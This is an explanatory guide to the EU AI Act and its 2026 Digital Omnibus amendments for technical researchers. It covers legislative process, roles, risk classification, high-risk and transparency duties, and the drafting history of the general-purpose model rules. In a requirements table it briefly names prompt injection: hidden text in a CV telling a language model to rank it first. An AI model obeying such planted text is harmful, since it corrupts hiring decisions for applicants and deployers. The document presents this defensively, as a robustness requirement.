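# The EU AI Act for technical researchers: how its rules on general-purpose AI were made, what they require, and how to contribute

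## What a technical researcher needs to know about EU law before reading the Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems, meaning working software such as a tool that sorts job applications, with stricter rules for uses that could cause more harm. Chapter V separately regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

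The first recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the law several aims: a single set of rules for the EU's internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, support for innovation, and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, and the EU's legislators wanted to avoid 27 separate national regimes. This market aim explains much of the Act's vocabulary, such as "importer", "distributor" and "placing on the market", which is also used in laws about products like toys and lifts.

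Suppose a small company in Lisbon sells a tool for screening CVs. The tool sends each CV to a language model that a larger company in California trained and sells access to. A supermarket chain in Poland uses the tool to decide whom to interview. The Act gives each of the three companies a different legal role, and most of the work of reading it is finding out which duties come with each role.

### How the EU makes a regulation

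A regulation applies in every member state without national parliaments having to turn it into national law, and individuals can rely on it directly in national courts, as EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* explains. According to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, a directive sets a result and lets each member state choose how to achieve it, generally within two years. The *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the EU institutions' shared drafting manual, gives an example: a regulation would read "Every company shall keep a register", while a directive would tell member states to ensure that every company keeps one. Because the Act is a regulation, the Lisbon company and the Polish supermarket read the same text, though national law still decides some related matters, such as which authority enforces the rules on systems.

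Three institutions make an EU regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend it, and it becomes law only when both agree on the same wording. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament adopted its position on the final text on 13 March 2024.

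Much of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not mention them. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 trilogues between 2019 and 2024. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Staff usually handle the more technical points in separate meetings, and the politicians settle the rest.

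Technical evidence has very little chance of changing a law if it arrives after a trilogue deal. Members of Parliament can still table amendments then, but any amendment that passed would reopen the talks with the Council. Trilogues are also poorly documented. Del Monte quotes an EU court on the "absence of detailed and uniform minutes". A researcher who wants to know why a definition took the form it did may find no public explanation beyond the recitals.

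### Articles, recitals and annexes

The 2024 text has 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes. Only the articles and annexes are legally binding. In the English version, readers can quickly tell articles from recitals by their verbs, since articles use "shall" and recitals use "should".

Recitals give the reasons for the articles, and the *Joint Practical Guide* forbids drafters from putting rules in them. They still help readers interpret an article when it is vague. For example, Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, but doesn't explain "infers". Recital 12 adds that the definition should not cover systems that run only on rules people wrote. Suppose the Lisbon company sold a script that rejects every CV that doesn't list a driving licence. People could argue from the article alone about whether the script is an AI system,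 but the recital clearly indicates that it is not.

When a recital conflicts with a clear article, however, the article prevails. The Court of Justice held in *Case C-162/97* that a law's preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions.

Annexes hold material too long or too technical for the articles. They are part of the law, but under the same drafting guide they may not create a duty that the articles lack, so the two have to be read together. For instance, Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists what belongs in it. Annex XII covers information for companies that build on a general-purpose model, and Annex XIII covers the criteria for designating one as having systemic risk (EU-OSHA, 2024).

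Article 3 defines the Act's main terms. Each should keep its defined meaning throughout the Act, even where engineers use the word differently. An EU law can also enter into force before its duties apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start to apply on staggered dates.

The AI Act has been amended, so older copies can give wrong answers about what it requires. Article 4, for example, used to require companies to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. It now calls for measures that support AI literacy, and expressly does not require companies to guarantee any person's level. Because an amending regulation consists largely of instructions to replace or delete particular paragraphs, *How to read EU legislation*, on the blog EU Law Analysis, recommends reading the consolidated version, where the EU has already merged the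 changes. For the AI Act, that version's EUR-Lex number is 02024R1689-20260727. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows each addition and deletion in colour. The reasons for the changes are in the amending regulation's recitals, so a reader of an amended article needs those as well as the Act's original recitals.

### Which texts bind, and how strongly

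The Act leaves much of its detail to other documents, which differ widely in legal force. A technical reader may find the least binding ones the most useful.

| Text | Who makes it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Binds directly | The AI Act |
| Delegated act | Commission, under a power that Parliament and Council limit and can revoke | Binds; can supplement or amend only non-essential parts of the law | Article 2(13): where product law already protects equally well, limits on some high-risk duties |
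| Implementing act | Commission, usually under the control of a committee of member states | Binds; sets uniform detail for carrying out the law | Article 68(1): rules for the scientific panel |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; gives a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites it | Standards for high-risk systems |
| Commission guidelines | Commission | Do not bind; state how the Commission reads the law | Guidelines on general-purpose models |
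| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with input from providers and others | Voluntary; helps a signatory show compliance, without a presumption | The code of July 2025 |

If the Lisbon company follows a harmonised standard on accuracy, for example, it gains a presumption of conformity, which means an authority must treat it as meeting the legal requirement that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A signatory of the Code of Practice has a weaker position, because the Commission still judges compliance case by case. The order of the last two rows means little, since the guidelines interpret duties and the code describes a way to meet them.

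Guidelines matter more in practice than their legal status suggests. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not legally binding, and the Court of Justice can interpret the Act differently. But for general-purpose models, the Commission both writes the guidelines and enforces the Act, so a provider that ignores them is relying on the Court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

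*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that releasing a model like ESM3, which designs proteins, could make biological weapons easier to develop. It concludes that the current rules probably cannot treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, because the Act itself is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly. The Commission can revise its guidelines whenever it chooses, but only a court ruling or a new law can settle an ambiguity in the Act for good.

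### Systems, models and the companies behind them

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems, whereas in everyday speech "the AI" may mean either a set of trained weights or the product around them. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its environment. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. A model becomes part of a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In the example, the Californian language model is the model and the Lisbon screening tool is the system.

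A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The Californian company is the model's provider, and the Act applies to it because Article 2 covers providers in any country that place models on the EU market.

Placing a system or model on the market means making it available in the EU for the *first* time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A free download counts if it is part of a commercial activity, and Recital 97 also lists software libraries, physical copies and APIs as ways to place a model on the market. The Californian company therefore places its model on the market when it first opens its API to customers in the EU, even though the weights never leave its data centre.

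The Lisbon company is also a provider, in its case of an AI system. Because that system integrates a model, the company is a downstream provider too. The supermarket chain is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not for a personal, non-professional activity. The job applicants are "affected persons" in the Act's language.

A company's roles depend on what it does, and it can hold several at once. If the supermarket built the tool itself and used it only for its own hiring, it would be both provider and deployer, since supplying a system for one's own use counts as "putting into service". If the Californian company launched a CV tool on top of its own model, it would also be a downstream provider of that tool, because Article 3(68) covers companies that integrate their own models.

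Article 2(6) of the Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore treats a university group that trains a model purely for its own experiments differently from a company that publishes one as part of its business.

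### The product-safety method

Most of these roles were familiar to product lawyers before the Act. The Austrian regulator RTR names the Medical Devices Regulation as one of the models for them. The underlying scheme is the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU laws that govern how products reach the European market. The laws date from 2008, and a regulation on market surveillance was added in 2019. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module within that framework and recommends the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, as the authoritative guide to how the framework works.

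An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, shows how the method works. The law sets a general "essential requirement" that the pump work safely for its intended purpose. Standards bodies turn that into technical specifications, such as a tolerance for the flow rate and a bench test to measure it. Before selling the pump, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements through a conformity assessment, and an independent body checks the riskier devices. The manufacturer then applies the CE marking, and national authorities monitor the product once it is on the market. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) finds the same division of labour in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, where the legislator defines the requirements and standards bodies and industry experts translate them into technical terms.

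The screening tool fits this scheme reasonably well. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, so the tool needs a conformity assessment. The Lisbon company can state what the tool is for, such as ranking applicants for supermarket jobs, and a tester then knows what data to collect and which errors matter.

Even here, the framework fits less well than it does for a pump. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act extends the framework from health and safety to fundamental rights, and an engineer cannot measure unfair treatment of applicants the way they can measure a pump's flow on a test bench. The method also depends on standards being ready in time, and they were not. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their delay as one reason why compliance had become a heavier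 burden than expected.

The method can't be applied in the same way to the language model underneath, because it starts from an intended purpose. Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its *intended purpose*, and foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose, but a model that drafts contracts, writes code and ranks CVs has no single purpose to measure against. No finite set of bench tests covers everything customers might build with the model, and its provider may never learn that a company in Lisbon is using it to screen job applicants. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space* also argues that the framework presupposes products with a specific purpose, so legislators had to write new provisions when large language models arrived.

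Those provisions define a general-purpose model by what it can do and place continuing duties on its provider. They do not require a conformity assessment or CE marking, which the Act reserves for systems. The Californian company can therefore release its model without the pre-sale check that the Lisbon company's tool must pass.

### Who supervises and who advises

The Act spreads oversight across EU and national bodies.

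- The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models and adopts the delegated acts, implementing acts and guidelines.
- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that does this work day to day. Article 3(47) treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission, so it has no separate legal powers.
- The AI Board, with one representative per member state, advises the Commission and national governments on applying the Act consistently.
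- The scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, particularly on general-purpose models, and can alert it to systemic risks.
- The advisory forum brings technical expertise from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia to the Board and the Commission. The European standards bodies have permanent seats.
- National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while national notifying authorities designate and monitor the independent bodies that carry out conformity assessments.

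In the example, the AI Office supervises the Californian model and a national market surveillance authority supervises the Lisbon tool, so a harmful ranking that originates in the model but appears in the tool may concern both. This split would largely disappear if the Californian company sold the screening tool itself. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not recruitment.

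## How the Act sorts AI systems by risk, and when each duty applies

Four questions, taken in order, settle which of the Act's rules apply to an AI system.

1. Does the Act cover the system at all (Articles 2 and 3)?
2. Does Article 5 prohibit what the system does?
3. Is the system high-risk (Article 6, with Annexes I and III)?
4. Does a transparency duty apply (Article 50)?

If Article 5 prohibits the practice, no further classification is needed. Otherwise, a system can be both high-risk and subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. If a system falls into none of these categories, few duties apply beyond the general one to support AI literacy.

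The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, so much of what follows describes duties the Lisbon company has to prepare for.

### Scope, and where the research exemptions stop

The Lisbon company's CV-screening tool is within the Act's scope because it infers a ranking from each CV, which makes it an AI system, and the company sells it in the EU. Moving abroad would not take the company outside the Act, because Article 2 also covers providers and deployers in other countries when the system's output is used in the EU. Publishing the tool under an open-source licence would not exempt it either, because the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover systems that are high-risk or that fall under Article 5 or Article 50. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and it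 puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

Article 2(6) exempts an AI system only while its *sole* purpose is scientific research and development. If a university group builds a CV ranker to study how language models treat gaps in employment, the ranker and its output are exempt. The exemption ends if the university's personnel office starts using the ranker to hire people. A commercial screening tool does not become exempt when a laboratory studies it, because its developer built it for the market.

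Article 2(8) exempts work done before release, by companies as well as universities. The Lisbon company can therefore train, compare and discard versions in-house without any duties under the Act. The exemption ends when the company releases the tool, or earlier if it starts testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Running the tool on last year's CVs, with no effect on anyone, should therefore remain exempt. Using it to rank the supermarket's current applicants is not exempt, even in a short pilot that the company calls research.

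Article 60 sets the conditions for such a pilot with a high-risk system. The company has to write a testing plan, get the market surveillance authority's approval and register the test. It also needs the applicants' informed consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard what the tool recommends. The pilot may last six months and can be extended once for six more. A pilot that meets all the conditions does not count as placing the tool on the market. The Omnibus also opened this route to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Data protection law applies whichever exemption a researcher relies on.

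### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The banned practices include manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, and normally only after a judge or an independent authority approves.

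Ranking CVs is not on the list of banned practices, but some features the Lisbon company might add are. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A video-interview feature that scored applicants' enthusiasm from their faces would very probably break this rule. A score based on the wording of a cover letter would probably not break it, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, and typed text is not biometric. The company would still have to check whether the tool is high-risk.

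The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), added two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks these bans if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system's design makes the material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material.

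The legality of an ordinary image generator can therefore depend on test results. A tester would need to find out whether users can repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical modification, and judge whether the safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably make the material less likely. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training and output filters.

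Recital 13 protects red-teaming that checks whether a system complies with the ban on child sexual abuse material, but this protection relies on a "without right" defence in national law. Evaluators should confirm that the defence exists in their country before generating anything.

### Whether a system is high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), concerns products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Annex I lists the relevant laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

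The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count. In an infusion pump, a program that stops the flow when it detects an air bubble is a safety component, while one that reminds staff to reorder tubing is not. A program that adjusts the flow to save medicine still counts if an error could give a patient an overdose, because under Article 6(1b) the new exclusions do not apply to components whose failure would be dangerous.

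The Lisbon tool is not part of any such product, so it can be high-risk only under Article 6(2), which points to the uses in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses that Annex III lists within these areas are high-risk. Point 4(a) lists recruitment and selection, including analysing and filtering job applications.

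Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The examples may still change before then.

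One of the draft's examples closely resembles the Lisbon tool. The system in the example compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters a list, such as the top five candidates. The European Commission treats it as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking. The Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and that adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose.

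#### The exception in Article 6(3)

A system that Annex III covers can still avoid the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
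- It performs a preparatory task for a later assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the exception's conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. The Lisbon tool does this, so the exception does not apply to it.

The European Commission's draft would exempt several simpler recruitment tools, including software that schedules interviews, checks bar membership against an official register, or files CV details in a database for recruiters to search. Small design changes can affect whether a tool is exempt. For example, a program that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen would be exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself would not.

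Splitting a product into modules does not exempt it from the rules. A module that only extracts dates and job titles from CVs might be exempt on its own, but if it feeds the Lisbon tool's ranking, the Commission would assess the whole configuration as one system.

Providers assess for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

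#### General-purpose systems

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This definition is hard to apply to chatbots, which providers seldom sell for a single use. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it, for example by showing the product sorting job applications.

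Suppose the Californian company sold a general chatbot as well as access to its model. It would have to rule out recruitment and every other high-risk use, clearly and in all its materials, or meet the high-risk requirements. Read literally, the draft could put many general assistants in the high-risk category, so this passage is one of the most important to check in the final version.

If the company properly excludes recruitment and the supermarket sets up the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, responsibility moves to the supermarket. Because it has changed the system's intended purpose, the supermarket becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

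### What high-risk systems must do

Articles 9 to 15 set the technical requirements. The right-hand column suggests what each could mean for the Lisbon tool.

| Article | Requirement | In the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life; test against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Decide before testing how often the tool may place a qualified applicant below the cut-off |
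| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; look for biases and mitigate them | Check that the test CVs include enough older applicants and people with foreign qualifications |
| 11: documentation | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date | Describe the model, prompts and test results so that an authority can assess them |
| 12: logging | Record events automatically | Record which version of the tool ranked each CV, and when |
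| 13: instructions | Tell deployers about the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations | Warn the supermarket if tests covered only CVs in English |
| 14: human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let recruiters reorder the list, and warn them against relying on it too much |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it; resist attacks | Withstand hidden text in a CV that tells the language model to rank it first |

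None of these articles sets a numerical pass mark. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Lisbon company has to choose and justify its own metrics and thresholds, at least until standards supply more detail. One competent tester might measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, though a tool could do well on that measure by copying the recruiters' prejudices. Another might compare its error rates for men and women.

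The Lisbon company also depends on a language model that it did not train, so it cannot examine the training data for bias and may not know when the model changes. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement in which the Californian company specifies the information, technical access and other help that the Lisbon company needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

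#### Testing for bias

Checking a hiring tool for discrimination often requires data that EU privacy law restricts, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The supermarket could therefore use such data to check its own rankings, and the Californian company could use it to test its model.

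Article 4a allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. Whoever runs the test must pseudonymise the data, limit and document access to it, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They may not pass the data to other parties, which makes it hard to share it with a university for an independent audit. Article 4a also does not cover researchers who are neither providers nor deployers.

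This permission already applies, well before the high-risk requirements do. The European Parliament and Council wanted providers to be able to find and correct biases while preparing for those requirements.

#### Who checks

Before release, the Lisbon company itself assesses its tool against Articles 9 to 15, signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the tool in the EU database. It also needs a quality management system, which smaller firms can run in a simplified form. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the work. For products under Annex I, the assessment that product law already requires also covers the AI requirements.

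Outside scrutiny of the Lisbon tool therefore begins only after it is on sale, when a market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation and logs. The company must keep the documentation for ten years and any logs it controls for at least six months. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. For prohibited practices, the limits are €35 million or 7%.

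As a deployer, the supermarket has its own duties. Article 26, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires it to follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, and monitor how the tool performs. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authority. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them.

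### Transparency duties

Article 50 covers situations where people might not realise they are dealing with AI or its output. It has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the system is high-risk.

- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way. There are exceptions, for example for tools that only help with standard editing.
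- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

The Lisbon tool triggers no duties under Article 50 if it only ranks CVs, because applicants never interact with it and it does not generate content. If the company adds a chatbot that asks applicants about their availability, the company must make clear to them that they are talking to a machine. If it adds a feature that writes rejection letters, it also has to consider the marking duty.

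*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026. The duties began thirteen days later. The Omnibus gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

### Why the EU changed the dates

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the standards meant to explain these duties in technical terms were not ready, and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the duties. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

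In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council argue that these gaps could keep the duties from being applied effectively and would significantly raise the cost of compliance. Without a standard, the Lisbon company, for example, would have to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means, possibly in a country with no authority to ask. An authority elsewhere could later disagree, and the company might have to repeat its tests. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also late.

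The legislators set fixed new dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, a delay of twelve months. Under the amended Article 113, these dates do not depend on the standards being ready. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

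| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; most rules on governance and penalties |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force, including the wider permission for bias testing |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; rules on real-world testing; Commission enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models |
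| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025; each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
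| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI in certain large EU databases, such as those for border control, if on the market before 2 August 2027 |

### The case against the delay

The delay helps providers but leaves the people their systems assess with less protection. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the Lisbon company to test its tool for bias or keep logs, or the supermarket to tell applicants about the tool. EU equality and data protection law still protects those applicants, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will find it harder to prove without the records the Act would have required. The recitals contain no estimate of the compliance costs the delay avoids or the harm it may allow.

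Missing standards are also a weaker reason to delay some duties than others. Standards are voluntary, and a company can keep logs, write documentation and let recruiters override a ranking without one. The argument for waiting is much stronger for accuracy and bias, where the Act sets no thresholds. A shorter delay limited to the accuracy and bias requirements would have solved part of the problem, though it would not have supplied the missing authorities.

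The delay could also have effects long after 2027. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus moved that cut-off along with the deadline. If the Lisbon company releases its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new private customers for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that releases an identical tool in January 2028 needs one. Companies therefore have a reason to release early and then avoid significant improvements to their design.

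This loophole is probably narrower for tools built on language models than for older software. Model suppliers often replace their models, and moving the Lisbon tool to a new one could well count as a significant change. A simple scoring program that never needs updating could stay outside the rules for much longer.

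## How rules for general-purpose models entered the law, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified systems by their intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. Over the next two and a half years, lawmakers first tried to leave such models out, then tried to put them under the high-risk rules, and finally wrote separate duties for them. Chapter V, which contains these duties, took most of its present shape in about eight weeks at the end of 2023.

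The drafts are the best evidence of how these rules entered the law. Many are marked "LIMITE", which restricts a Council document's circulation, but journalists obtained some of them during the talks. The drafts show what changed between versions but often not why, especially for changes made in the final days, when negotiators settled the compute threshold.

### The Council's first drafts

The Council's presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the country that holds it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia was the first to do this for the AI Act. It received written comments from eighteen member states, according to a Council of the EU progress report, and proposed a new Article 52a at the end of November 2021. Under this article, releasing a "general purpose AI system" would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who then gave the system a regulated purpose,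 or built it into a product with one, would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

*Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note by Open Future, a think tank that works on open digital resources, reproduces the presidency's reasoning. The presidency argued that systems for general functions, such as translation or image recognition, have no intended purpose in the Act's sense, so releasing them should not trigger its requirements. This argument followed from the product-safety method, but the exclusion would have made the Lisbon company solely responsible for biases in a model whose training data it had never seen.

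France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. France wanted to divide duties more fairly between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that use them in high-risk systems.

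Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that customers *might* use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. The draft left out logging and human oversight, presumably because they depend on the finished product. The provider would check its own compliance and give companies like the Lisbon one the information they needed.

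Because general-purpose systems lacked an intended purpose, the French draft required their providers to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as "possible use" in a high-risk setting. The Californian company would therefore have had to manage the risks of recruitment, exam marking, border control and every other high-risk use, on behalf of customers it did not know.

The draft exempted a provider from these duties if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. The provider of a popular chatbot would nearly always have such a reason. The draft also exempted small and medium-sized companies, whatever their customers built, so a start-up with fifty employees could have supplied the model behind hundreds of hiring tools without owing any of the duties.

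The Czech presidency's text kept the principle of regulating general-purpose systems but left the Commission to define the duties later, through implementing acts. The member states unanimously adopted the text on 6 December 2022 as the Council's "general approach", its position for the talks with Parliament.

The Council's provisions on general-purpose models predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a week before the Council adopted its common position. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that these provisions had not changed since a Czech draft of late September. ChatGPT had more effect in Parliament, which had not yet settled its position.

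### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b regulated "foundation models", which a law-firm summary on LexBlog describes as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The duties attached to the model itself, whatever anyone used it for and whether or not its developer had released it as open source. Before release, a provider would have had to:

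- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to democracy and the environment, with help from independent experts
- check its data sources for suitability and bias
- test the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity
- reduce its energy use
- write technical documentation, and instructions for downstream providers
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

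Providers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

In June 2023, researchers at Stanford University scored ten providers against Parliament's draft to see how close they already were to meeting it. To build the test, described in their *Methodology*, they searched the draft for "foundation model" and related terms and found most of the requirements in Article 28b and Annex VIII. They then read all 349 pages in order to catch more general provisions that also applied, and recorded the exact wording and position of each one before filtering the list.

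None of the ten providers met every requirement the researchers scored. A low score is weak evidence of careless development, because a company may run tests it never publishes. It is better evidence that Article 28b would have forced providers to disclose more.

### Spain's two tiers

Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU for the decisive half-year. It set out its plan on 17 October 2023 in a note to the member states, the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023).

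All providers of foundation models would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tools, inform downstream providers and let them test it. Providers of "very capable" models would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, and would have to submit to regular red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. The new AI Office would vet the red-teamers, and independent auditors or researchers would check that the provider met its transparency duties.

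Spain also proposed risk duties for general-purpose *systems* with at least 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Some readers therefore counted three tiers, although only two concerned models.

The trilogue of 24 October seemed to bring agreement close. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that Parliament gave up its uniform rules for all foundation models and accepted tiers. The stricter tier would mainly affect the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. In early November Spain also proposed enforcement powers that would have let the Commission demand access to a model and impose sanctions, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*.

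### The three-country paper and the deal

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy, three of the Council's largest members, rejected the plan in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). This was a "non-paper", an informal document that governments circulate to influence a negotiation. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division of those models into two tiers.

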